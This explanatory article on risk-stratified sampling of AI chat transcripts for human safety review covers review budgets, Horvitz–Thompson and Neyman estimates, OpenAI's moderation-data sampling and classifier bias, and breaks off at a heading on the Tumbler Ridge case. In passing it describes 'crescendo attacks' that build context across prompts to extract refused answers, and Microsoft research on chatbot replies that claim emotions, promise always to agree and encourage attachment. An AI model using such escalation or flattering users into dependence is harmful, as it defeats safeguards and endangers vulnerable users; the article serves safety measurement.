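# Risk-stratified sampling of chat transcripts for human safety review

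## What reviewers can read and how samples are drawn

A chat transcript is the written record of a person's exchange with an AI chatbot. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic store large numbers of these records, and their staff and contractors read a small part of them to catch people who use the product to cause harm and to learn how often the product gives harmful answers. Risk-stratified sampling is one way to choose which transcripts they read. An automated system groups the conversations by how risky they look, and the company draws at random from every group, taking a larger share from the riskier ones.

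The method comes from survey statistics, where most of the theory dates from the 1930s to the 1950s. Tax authorities, auditors and card issuers have long had the same problem of holding far more records than their inspectors can open. Simpler alternatives are to read the transcripts an automated system scores as most dangerous, those of the heaviest users, the longest conversations, or the ones users complain about. All of these methods draw on the same limited review budget, which is the number of transcripts, or hours of reading, that human reviewers can get through in a given period.

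### Why people read chats, and why they read so few

According to OpenAI's help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, or to improve the company's models (unless the user has opted out). A support request or legal matter usually concerns a particular chat, but to investigate abuse or improve its models, the company has to choose which chats to read.

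Google's reviewers read Gemini chats for the same two purposes. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (March 2026) and the answers to privacy questions published with it (May 2026), human reviewers read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest better ones. They also read chats to keep the service safe and to deal with violations of its terms. Users can stop future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but people may still read those chats for safety or enforcement.

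Automated systems do most of the screening. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026) lists classifiers (models that assign a text to a category such as "violent threat"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users can also report content. Staff then "may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions". Anthropic follows a similar order. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), specially prompted or trained versions of its model Claude check for violations during a conversation, and several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm.

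People still read transcripts for two reasons. The first is that automated detectors fail in ways that only reading reveals. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other bodies, gives a small example. The researchers wanted to know how often AI models had refused tasks in a test of hacking skill, so they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals. When the researchers read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals that contained none of those words, and they had to build a better detector. The second reason is that some decisions have serious consequences for users. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires, OpenAI stated that findings of violations that can lead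 to a user losing their account typically result from manual review by trained agents.

Reviewers cannot read every conversation because there are too many. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November, ChatGPT's figure had risen from one billion to 1.2 billion in two months, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry reported in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). If each of those 1.2 billion users held one conversation a week and a reviewer needed two minutes to read it, reading everything would take 40 million hours a week, or the full-time work of a million people. Both assumptions are guesses, and probably low ones, but no plausible correction would make the total manageable for a review team.

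The flagged material alone is a lot to review. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. Under the procedure OpenAI described for 2024, a human moderator checks the images and videos its child-abuse classifiers flag before the company reports them. If that still holds, this one category of harm requires hundreds of human decisions a day, in addition to any review of unflagged conversations.

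Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical and suggest ways to save reviewers time. Reviewers can read some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, or read about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. They also advise oversampling rare but important categories. In their example, 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis. A random sample of a thousand would contain about 50 of those, which is enough to learn something from. The harms that companies worry about most are probably far rarer, so a sample of that size may contain none.

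### Messages, conversations and accounts

Before drawing a sample, a company has to choose the unit of review, which is the item it draws and the reviewer judges. The unit can be a message, a conversation or an account.

A single message is quick to read and easy for a classifier to score, but it may not show what is happening in the conversation. Dubois and colleagues list several signals that appear only across a conversation. In a "crescendo attack", for instance, a user builds up context over many prompts until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the outset, and each message may look harmless on its own. A single refusal can also mislead, because a model can refuse early and comply later. For this reason, the same researchers decided against having their refusal detector stop at the first refusal and had it go through whole transcripts. Whole transcripts take longer to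 read than single messages, so reviewers can cover fewer of them in the same number of hours.

Reviewing an account also shows the user's history across conversations. Someone may ask twenty questions in separate chats, each innocent on its own, and combine the answers elsewhere. Companies also enforce their rules largely at the account level. OpenAI reported for 2024 that an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and that repeated misuse can lead the company to disable a service or close the account. Anthropic also monitors conversations but takes action on accounts. A reviewer may therefore judge a single conversation, but the resulting action affects everything the user does with the product.

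Privacy rules can limit reviewers to single conversations. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. According to Anthropic's help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates data from the user's ID before anyone reviews it for model improvement. A reviewer working under such a rule can judge a conversation but cannot check whether the user has asked for the same thing before. Reviewers will therefore miss harm that is visible only across a user's conversations, however well the company samples.

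The base rate, which is the share of all units that are harmful whether or not anyone has noticed them, also depends on the unit. Suppose 200,000 accounts produce a million conversations of twenty messages each, and 1,000 of those conversations contain a single harmful message, all from 100 accounts. The base rate is then 0.1% of conversations, 0.05% of accounts and 0.005% of messages. If a company published one of these figures without naming the unit, a reader could be wrong by a factor of twenty.

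Published enforcement counts can't be used to work out a base rate. OpenAI says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it sometimes takes several actions over one piece of content, such as restricting the content and terminating the account, and counts each action separately. The number of actions therefore exceeds the number of offending items. The same tables also include both warnings to users and suspensions of service.

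When every conversation has the same chance of being drawn, users with more conversations are more likely to have one read. If a company draws one conversation in a thousand at random, an account with a single conversation has a 0.1% chance of being read. An account with 200 conversations has an 18% chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them.

### Finding cases and measuring how many there are

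Reviewers may want to find harmful cases, because each one could call for a ban, a report to the authorities or a fix to the model. Or they may want to measure how many harmful cases there are, so that the company can tell whether a new model is worse than the last one or whether its classifiers miss many of them.

Two measures of how well a review finds harm are yield, the share of reviewed units that prove harmful, and coverage, the share of all harmful units that the review finds. Machine-learning papers call them precision and recall. Yield can be high while coverage is very low. If a team reads ten transcripts and finds ten violations, its yield is 100%, but if there were 10,000 violations that month, its coverage is 0.1%. The team can calculate yield as soon as it finishes reading, but calculating coverage also requires an estimate of how many violations are in the transcripts it did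 not read.

An estimate of the base rate depends on how the company drew the sample. A unit's inclusion probability is the chance that the draw will pick it. In a probability sample, every unit's inclusion probability is known in advance and above zero. Prevalence here means an estimate of the base rate from such a sample. Flagged conversations are not a probability sample of all conversations, because the unflagged ones had no chance of being picked.

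OpenAI's work for 2024 included both finding and measuring. To find harms, human investigators searched particular services for specific kinds of abuse, such as attempts to defraud people. To measure accuracy, human raters periodically checked the outputs of its automated systems. The company did not specify whether those raters also saw material that the systems had passed as harmless. This matters because raters who check only what a classifier flagged can measure its yield but not its coverage. To measure coverage, they must also read some of what it let through, as Dubois and colleagues advise for any detector that reports only its positive findings.

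Practitioners outside the safety field give similar advice. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) write for engineers who need to find faults in AI products (a "trace" is the log of one interaction). They order the usual methods from the most exploratory to the most targeted and name a weakness for each. A small random batch can miss rare cases. A classifier favours the kinds of problem it can already detect. Selection by negative feedback misses whatever users do not report. They recommend relying more on targeted signals as one learns more about the data, but keeping some random traces in every batch. These traces form a random floor, the part of the review budget that goes to units drawn at random, whatever their score. The floor also guards against feedback bias, the distortion that arises when a classifier is trained only on the units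 it selected for review.

### A million conversations and a thousand slots

An invented example shows how the two aims compete for the same review budget. A company has 1,000,000 conversations from one month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000 conversations. A classifier has scored every conversation by how likely its text is to break a policy. The company sets two thresholds on that score to sort the conversations into three groups, called strata, before sampling.

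| Stratum | Conversations | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5,000 | 600 | 12% |
| Middle score | 45,000 | 250 | 0.56% |
| Low score | 950,000 | 150 | 0.016% |

This classifier is fairly good. The high stratum holds 0.5% of the conversations but 60% of the harmful ones. The company knows only the conversation counts. The table includes the harmful counts so that readers can check each method against them. The example also assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

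To turn a sample into an estimate of the total, statisticians use a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Each reviewed unit gets a weight of one over its inclusion probability:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $s$ is the set of reviewed conversations, $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ proved harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability. A conversation that had a 1 in 200 chance of being drawn should count for 200, because on average 199 others like it were not drawn. The estimate equals the true total when averaged over all the samples the company might have drawn. This holds however uneven the inclusion probabilities are, as long as none is zero.

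Being right on average is not worth much if single estimates scatter widely. The standard error measures the scatter: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth over repeated draws. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ conversations, a share $p_h$ of them harmful, and reviewers read $n_h$ of them, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{N_h^2 \, p_h (1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

(This leaves out a small correction for never drawing the same conversation twice, which changes little here.)

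Under **uniform sampling**, the company ignores the scores and draws 1,000 conversations at random. Each conversation has an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000 and so a weight of 1,000. One conversation in a thousand is harmful, so reviewers find one on average. With a single stratum, the formula gives a standard error of $1{,}000{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999 / 1{,}000}$, or almost exactly 1,000, which is as large as the true total. In 37% of such samples there is no harmful conversation, and the company estimates a total of zero. Another 37% contain one, and the estimate happens to be exactly right. The rest contain two or more, and the estimate is at least double the true total.

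If reviewers sample only the high stratum, they read 1,000 of its 5,000 high-scoring conversations and find about 120 harmful ones, a hundred times as many as before. Each has a weight of 5, so the estimate for this stratum is about 600, with a standard error of about 50. This measures the high stratum very well, but the other 995,000 conversations had an inclusion probability of zero, so reviewers can't tell from the sample whether those contain 400 harmful ones, the actual number, or 40,000.

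A 700/200/100 split gives most of the review budget to the high stratum and the rest to the middle and low strata. Reviewers can expect to see about 85 harmful conversations: 84 from the high stratum, about 1 from the middle and 0.02 from the low. Every conversation has some chance of selection, so the company can estimate the total number of harmful conversations without bias. But the weights are very uneven. Each harmful conversation in the sample counts as about 7 in the estimate if it comes from the high stratum, 225 if it comes from the middle and 9,500 if it comes from the low. The terms under the square root are about 3,800 for the high stratum, 55,900 for the middle and 1,424,800 for the low. They add up to roughly 1,484,500, so the standard error is about 1,220.

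The compromise therefore gives a less accurate estimate than sampling at random. Nearly all of the error (96% of the sum) comes from the low stratum, where 100 reviews represent 950,000 conversations. In about 98 samples out of 100, those reviews find no harmful conversations, and the estimate is about 850. In the remaining one or two, they find one, which adds 9,500 to the estimate. A company that ran this design every month would see steady estimates, all a little low, and then one month a jump that looked like a sharp rise in harmful conversations.

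**Neyman allocation.** In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed sample among strata so as to make the standard error as small as possible:

$$n_h = n \, \frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

$S_h$ is the standard deviation within the stratum, which measures how much its units differ from one another. For a yes-or-no property such as "harmful", it equals $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. The formula allocates more reviews to strata that are larger or more mixed.

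| Stratum | $N_h$ | $S_h$ | $N_h S_h$ | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5,000 | 0.3250 | 1,625 | 96 |
| Middle score | 45,000 | 0.0743 | 3,345 | 198 |
| Low score | 950,000 | 0.01256 | 11,936 | 706 |
| Sum | 1,000,000 | | 16,906 | 1,000 |

Seven in ten reviews go to the stratum where harm is rarest. Its conversations are nearly all alike, but there are so many that a small uncertainty in their rate of harm becomes a large uncertainty in the total. Under this allocation, the standard error is the sum in the table divided by the square root of the sample size, $16{,}906 / \sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 535. Uniform sampling would need about 3,500 reviews to match that. However, reviewers find only about 13 harmful conversations under this allocation: 11.5 from the high stratum, 1.1 from the middle and 0.1 from the low.

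| Allocation (high/middle/low) | Harmful conversations found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (about 5/45/950) | 1 | 1,000 |
| High stratum only (1,000/0/0) | 120 | no valid estimate |
| Mostly high (700/200/100) | 85 | 1,220 |
| Neyman (96/198/706) | 13 | 535 |

(Because the example has as many slots as harmful conversations, yield and coverage happen to be equal in each row: 12% for the high stratum only, 1.3% for Neyman.)

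The best way to divide a review budget depends on whether the team wants to find harmful conversations or estimate how common they are. Each review in the high stratum finds 0.12 harmful conversations on average, compared with 0.00016 in the low stratum, so a team that wants to find cases should read the entire high stratum before sampling elsewhere. A team that wants to estimate prevalence knows enough about the high stratum after a hundred reviews and should spend most of its time on conversations that are almost certainly harmless, which is hard to ask of people whose job is to stop harm.

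### How far a middle course works

The conflict is less severe between the extremes. The Reserve Bank of Australia faced a version of it when testing a language model that picks out paragraphs about wages in notes of the bank's talks with firms. According to *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), the model scored only 7% of paragraphs above its threshold of 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would have included only about 42 of them. The bank's economists instead divided the paragraphs into ten bands by score, drew the same number from each, and weighted the results by band size.

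To measure the benefit, they simulated a population of 400,000 paragraphs and drew a thousand samples of 600 with each method. Both methods gave the right answer on average. Using the score bands reduced the variance of the estimates modestly for precision (from 0.045 to 0.036) and much more for recall (from 0.034 to 0.014). Recall probably gained more because it depends on the relevant paragraphs, and a random sample contains few of them.

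For the million conversations, the same equal split gives each stratum 333 reviews. Reviewers would find about 42 harmful conversations, more than three times as many as under Neyman allocation, and the standard error would be about 685, which is 28% larger. The 700/200/100 split does much worse because it gives too few reviews to the low stratum, where the error falls quickly over the first few hundred reviews and slowly after that. A company could also skip the strata and draw each conversation with a probability proportional to its risk, and the Horvitz–Thompson weights would work the same way.

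However, harmful chats are probably harder to measure than paragraphs about wages. At a base rate of 0.1%, even Neyman's standard error of 535 gives a poor estimate. The company could tell that it has about a thousand harmful conversations a month rather than ten thousand, but it could not detect a rise of a third from one month to the next. Reviewers would have to read more than 25,000 conversations to bring the standard error down to 100.

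The company would not know the true standard error of 535, because that figure depends on the true harm rates. It has to estimate the standard error from the same sample. In 89% of samples, the 706 reviews in the low stratum find no harm. The usual calculation then treats that stratum as uniform and free of error, so missing the harm there lowers the reported standard error to around 290 and makes the estimate look more precise.

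Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimated total most in the low stratum. Each conversation marked harmful there has a weight of about 1,350 under Neyman allocation, so wrongly marking one harmless chat as harmful more than doubles the total. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters for subjective properties such as harmfulness, because people often disagree about them. Having two reviewers read every conversation would halve the sample, but so few conversations in the low stratum are marked harmful that getting second and third opinions on each of those adds almost no work.

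Neyman's formula also requires the rates before anyone has measured them. Companies can use last month's figures or a small trial. But if a trial of 100 conversations from the low stratum turns up only clean ones, the estimated $S_h$ is zero and the formula assigns that stratum no slots. In effect, reviewers are back to reading only the suspicious conversations. A random floor prevents this by keeping some slots in the low stratum whatever the formula gives.

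### What a hundred clean reviews allow

How much reassurance should a company take from those hundred clean conversations? If a share $p$ of the stratum is harmful, the chance that $n$ random reviews all come up clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and for small $p$ that means

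$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no harmful cases in $n$ reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful cases runs from zero to $3/n$.

For 100 clean reviews, the upper limit is 3%. In a stratum of 950,000 conversations, that means up to 28,500 missed cases. The true number in the example is 150, and the total for all strata is 1,000. A manager who hears that reviewers checked 100 low-scoring conversations and found nothing wrong therefore knows only that the low stratum contains somewhere between no cases and about 28 times the actual total for all strata.

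The limit falls slowly as reviewers read more conversations. If they find no harm in any of the 706 that Neyman allocation assigns to the low stratum, the limit falls to about 0.42%, or some 4,000 conversations. To lower it to 150, they would need to review 19,000 conversations without finding harm, which is nineteen times the entire budget. A sample that large would very likely include harm, because at the true rate a random 19,000 would contain three harmful conversations on average.

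A company therefore learns only a limited amount about what its classifier misses by drawing more low-scoring conversations at random. It has to divide the low-scoring stratum using some signal other than the score, so that harm is more concentrated in some parts. Dubois and colleagues suggest one way to do this for rare behaviour. An analyst first runs a broader, less exact detector over a larger body of transcripts, and people then read what it flags. A user's complaint, the length of the conversation or its topic could serve the same purpose, provided the signal picks up harm that the classifier does not.

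## Selection by classifier score: OpenAI's moderation data

The simplest way to use a classifier score is to give reviewers the highest-scoring texts. OpenAI was already using a more varied method in 2022, a few months before it released ChatGPT. Developers were then sending prompts to its models through a programming interface, and *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company picked texts from this traffic for people to label. OpenAI used the labels to train the next version of its moderation classifier, so the reviewers weren't deciding whether to ban anyone.

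The classifier gave each text eight scores between 0 and 1. Five were for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three were for severe forms of the first three: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

OpenAI still builds its moderation model in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training data comes from a repeated cycle that combines de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and some synthetic text. In active learning, the current model's scores help decide which examples people label next.

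### Three draws from the same traffic

OpenAI began with a large random batch of production traffic. It masked personal information and scored every text with its latest classifier. It then used three methods in parallel to choose texts for labelling.

Markov and colleagues picked some texts from the batch at random, whatever their score, so that part of the labelled data kept the same mix as real traffic. They don't give the size of this random floor.

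OpenAI also set a score threshold for each category and sampled at random from the texts above it. The threshold selects likely violations, and the random sampling lets labellers see texts from the whole range above it, not just the most blatant ones.

The last group consisted of texts with scores closest to 0.5 in some category, where the score barely favors either label. Choosing such texts is called uncertainty sampling, a method that dates from 1994 work on text classifiers.

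OpenAI then pooled the three groups and adjusted the mix using the texts' metadata, weighting each metadata group in proportion to the square root of its size. The paper doesn't specify the metadata. If it recorded language, and the pool held 10,000 English texts and 100 Khmer ones, proportional sampling would take 100 English texts for every Khmer one, while square-root weighting would take 10.

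Only the random texts are of much use for measuring prevalence, and they give a rough estimate for rare harms. Among the user prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At a rate of 0.017%, a team would have to label an average of about 5,900 random prompts to find one hateful threat.

### What the targeted draws found

To test the method, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples and improved it over three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 of them, had people label those and retrained the model. They ran the procedure once with the mixture of draws and once with random draws only.

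About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Both shares are far above the 0.1% in the invented example of a million conversations, partly because OpenAI's categories include ordinary erotica. The last column below is calculated from the random shares, assuming they apply to the roughly 6,000 texts labelled over the three rounds.

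| Category | Random | Active learning | Ratio | Random finds in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 |
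| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 |

Markov and colleagues don't explain why the gain ranges from 10-fold to 22-fold. Some of the spread is probably due to chance. The largest ratio, for hateful threats, is based on about two examples found by random sampling, and one more would have cut the ratio by a third.

Active learning raised the share of self-harm texts twentyfold and that of sexual content involving minors only tenfold, although a version of the classifier trained only on public data was much worse at recognising self-harm. In the same paper, Markov and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average yield across all levels of coverage, with 1 as a perfect score. On production texts, that version scored 0.592 for sexual content involving minors and 0.063 for self-harm. It had a larger training set than the version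 in the sampling experiment, so the comparison is loose. Still, these results don't support the expectation that gains are larger in categories the classifier already recognises well, where its high scores are more often right.

The sampling method may explain part of the difference. All the categories share the same 2,000 slots, and sexual content filled a quarter of them. The severe categories also overlap with the broader ones, so a draw aimed at hate will include some threats.

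Random sampling found enough harassment that its low ratio is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI defined harassment as content that may be used to torment or annoy people in real life, and a text often doesn't reveal how someone will use it. Even after OpenAI added 60,000 labelled production texts to the training data, the classifier's accuracy was only 0.453 on harassment, compared with 0.843 on hate.

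### Why high scores find and middling scores teach

Suppose the scores are accurate, meaning that a share $p$ of the texts scoring $p$ are harmful. A reviewer will then find about 98 harmful texts in a hundred that score 0.98, and about 50 in a hundred that score 0.5. Reading the highest-scoring texts first therefore finds the most cases.

The value of a label for training depends on how far it differs from the score. Write $y = 1$ for a harmful text and $y = 0$ for a harmless one. Under the usual training method for such classifiers, each example pushes the model's output by an amount proportional to $y - p$. The average squared size of that push is

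$$E[(y-p)^2] = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.02 at a score of 0.98, so by this measure the middling text teaches the model nearly 13 times as much. The label on a text scoring 0.98 almost always confirms what the classifier already had. (The quantity $p(1-p)$ is also the variance within a stratum, whose square root appears in Neyman's formula.)

A text can score 0.5 because people disagree about it, and one more label on such a text mostly adds noise. The most instructive text is a harmful one with a score near zero, where the push is almost as large as it can be. The formula gives these texts a low average value only because it treats the score as the true probability of harm, and neither the threshold draws nor the uncertainty draws will pick them.

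Selecting texts by classifier score can create feedback bias. If the classifier gives texts with some type of harm a score of 0.001, nobody labels them, and the retrained classifier scores them at 0.001 again. Random draws can break the cycle, but slowly. If 500 of every 2,000 labelled texts are random and one text in 10,000 contains the unrecognised harm, labellers will see an example about once in twenty rounds.

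In OpenAI's experiment, active learning improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category. However, Markov and colleagues tested only the full mixture, so the result doesn't show whether the uncertain texts or the high-scoring ones accounted for most of the improvement.

### Harms without a score

Sampling by score threshold can only target harms that the classifier has a category for. None of OpenAI's eight categories in 2022 covered instructions for crimes such as fraud or theft, so a polite request for help with a scam could score low on all of them. A random draw could still pick that request, but labellers using a fixed list of categories might well mark it as safe. OpenAI's current model has 13 categories, including one for advice on illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as its example.

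A model that applies a written policy can cover a new harm sooner than a trained classifier can, because the company only has to edit the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes the company's downloadable model of this type, says the approach works especially well when a harm is still evolving or when developers have too few examples to train a classifier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Somebody has to notice a harm before writing a policy about it, and grouping chats by topic, as Anthropic's tool Clio does, is one way to notice harms that nobody has named yet.

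Coded language creates a different gap because the text belongs to an existing category but doesn't look like it. Markov and colleagues reported that their classifier was not strong at handling typos and deliberate disguises. When they reduced texts to the characters that drove the score, a slur typed with spaces between its letters became "e s". Deliberately disguised text is therefore likely to score low, where only random sampling would select it.

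OpenAI's checks on its labellers had a related weakness. Auditing labels at random was inefficient because nearly all texts are harmless and labellers almost always get those right. So in each category the auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5, and used the second ten to estimate coverage. Harmful texts that both the labellers and the classifier missed were in neither group, so any such texts would make the coverage estimate too high.

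The third gap is harm that builds up over many messages, which a classifier can't detect by scoring one text at a time. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that psychological harm from chatbots depends on the user's circumstances and may emerge only over repeated conversations. They therefore look for eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies that could contribute to harm, rather than for the harm itself. These include claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships, and promising always to agree with the user.

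Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in a collection of chats linked to delusions. If the chatbot had just claimed to have emotions, it was 3.6 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. For replies that encouraged the user's attachment, the figure was 7.3. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply far more often than expected by chance. A company could therefore count the detections in each conversation and sample the conversations with many of them. It isn't yet known which patterns are associated with actual harm. Akpinar and colleagues say establishing this would require separate long-term studies of users, and they warn against using the detections to judge particular people.

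### Yield in a test and in live traffic

A threshold that works well in testing can flag more items than reviewers can handle once the classifier runs on real traffic. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, and its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on this problem. ROOST, which makes a free review tool that works with the classifier, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision can be very different on a test set and on real-world traffic.

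The base rate is a large part of the reason. If $b$ is the base rate, $c$ the coverage and $f$ the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, then

$$\text{yield} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 90% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its yield (the share of flagged items that are harmful) is 99%. The yield drops to 8% in traffic where one item in a thousand is harmful, and to below 1% at one in ten thousand. The classifier's error rates are the same in all three cases, but in the last one reviewers would open more than a hundred harmless items for every harmful one.

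OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. Finding the same number with 52% as many flags would make each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which agrees with OpenAI's own "about twice". Reviewers would have about half as many flagged images to look at, which matters a great deal with this material. But the comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

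Two companies that tried the classifier early reported their results. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different traffic, so another company couldn't use either to plan how many reviewers it needs.

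The Microsoft detectors show a similar drop on text. The cheapest, a simple linear model, had a yield of 76% on the held-out test data. Akpinar and colleagues also ran it on excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, and checked a weighted sample of 100 flags from two of their detectors. The linear model's yield fell to about 38%, though the sample was small, the margin of error was wide, and the change in language may matter as much as the change in base rate. When a large language model checked the linear model's flags, the yield on the Replika excerpts rose to 76%. This second check can only remove flags, not recover cases the linear model missed, so the researchers set the linear model's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the positive cases in their development data.

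The human labels in this study came from a targeted sample. Akpinar and colleagues generated 47,062 chatbot replies, many from prompts designed to provoke the eight behaviours, and had a language model label each reply for each behaviour. Only 2.7% of those labels were positive. One human annotator then checked 2,959 labels on 644 replies. A uniform sample of that size would have contained about 80 positives, or ten per behaviour, which is very few for testing a detector. The researchers instead balanced positive and negative cases and stratified the sample.

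Human and model agreed on 92.4% of these labels, but the sample had an artificial mix, and Akpinar and colleagues say the figure isn't an accuracy rate for the population. They also can't estimate coverage or prevalence in the real conversations, because they checked only flagged replies there. For live products, they suggest testing detectors on synthetic and outside data so that staff don't routinely read users' chats. This is better for privacy, but a company that did only this couldn't learn directly what its detectors miss in its own users' chats.

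### Whose texts the classifier gets wrong

When text is selected for review by classifier score, a false alarm means that a reviewer reads a harmless person's text. Some people's text is more likely to cause false alarms than others'. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and Markov and colleagues acknowledged that the word "gay" could raise the hate score and "her" could raise the sexual content score. They traced one such error to the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so the phrase alone could trigger the label.

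To correct this, they added 69,000 synthetic examples that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets. Accuracy on hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, but some bias remained.

Dialect causes similar errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as they were other tweets. The bias came in part from the human labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in. In active learning, drawing more texts for labelling doesn't help if the annotators make the same mistake each time.

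Those were research models, but Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found errors in both directions in five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. They sent the services five million queries and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate expressed in coded terms. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the other three.

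There is less evidence on other languages. In 2022 only about 5% of OpenAI's training examples were not in English, and the company had not rigorously tested the classifier on non-English text. In its 2026 document for developers, OpenAI says the current model is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, but gives no error rates by language or dialect. It does report accuracy by topic, which varies widely, from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These figures come from a test done when the model was released in September 2024. With the same review budget for each topic, reviewers would probably miss far more harmful content in the last two.

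The style of a conversation can also matter. In the Replika excerpts, Microsoft's language-model judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77% contained actions written between asterisks, as in role-play, compared with 25% of the others. Akpinar and colleagues don't know whether the judge classified these replies correctly or misclassified fiction as literal claims. If it misclassified them, a company that sampled by this score would mostly read the chats of people who enjoy role-play.

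*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal of OpenAI's image classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The share of images it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as large for Black children as for the other groups. OpenAI's model card also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect that other companies' classifiers have similar ones, but those companies have not published comparable figures.

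OpenAI could measure this gap because its test set contained images already known to show abuse, from past cases at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. No such archive exists for most harms in chat transcripts, so a company would have to build one from conversations its classifier had not flagged.

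## The Tumbler Ridge account: from automatic flag to human decision

A classifier score only determines which chats people read, and the readers must then decide what to do about them. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a Canadian user who would kill eight people the following February. Staff read her chats, and the company banned her but did not tell the police.

### From June 2025 to February 2026

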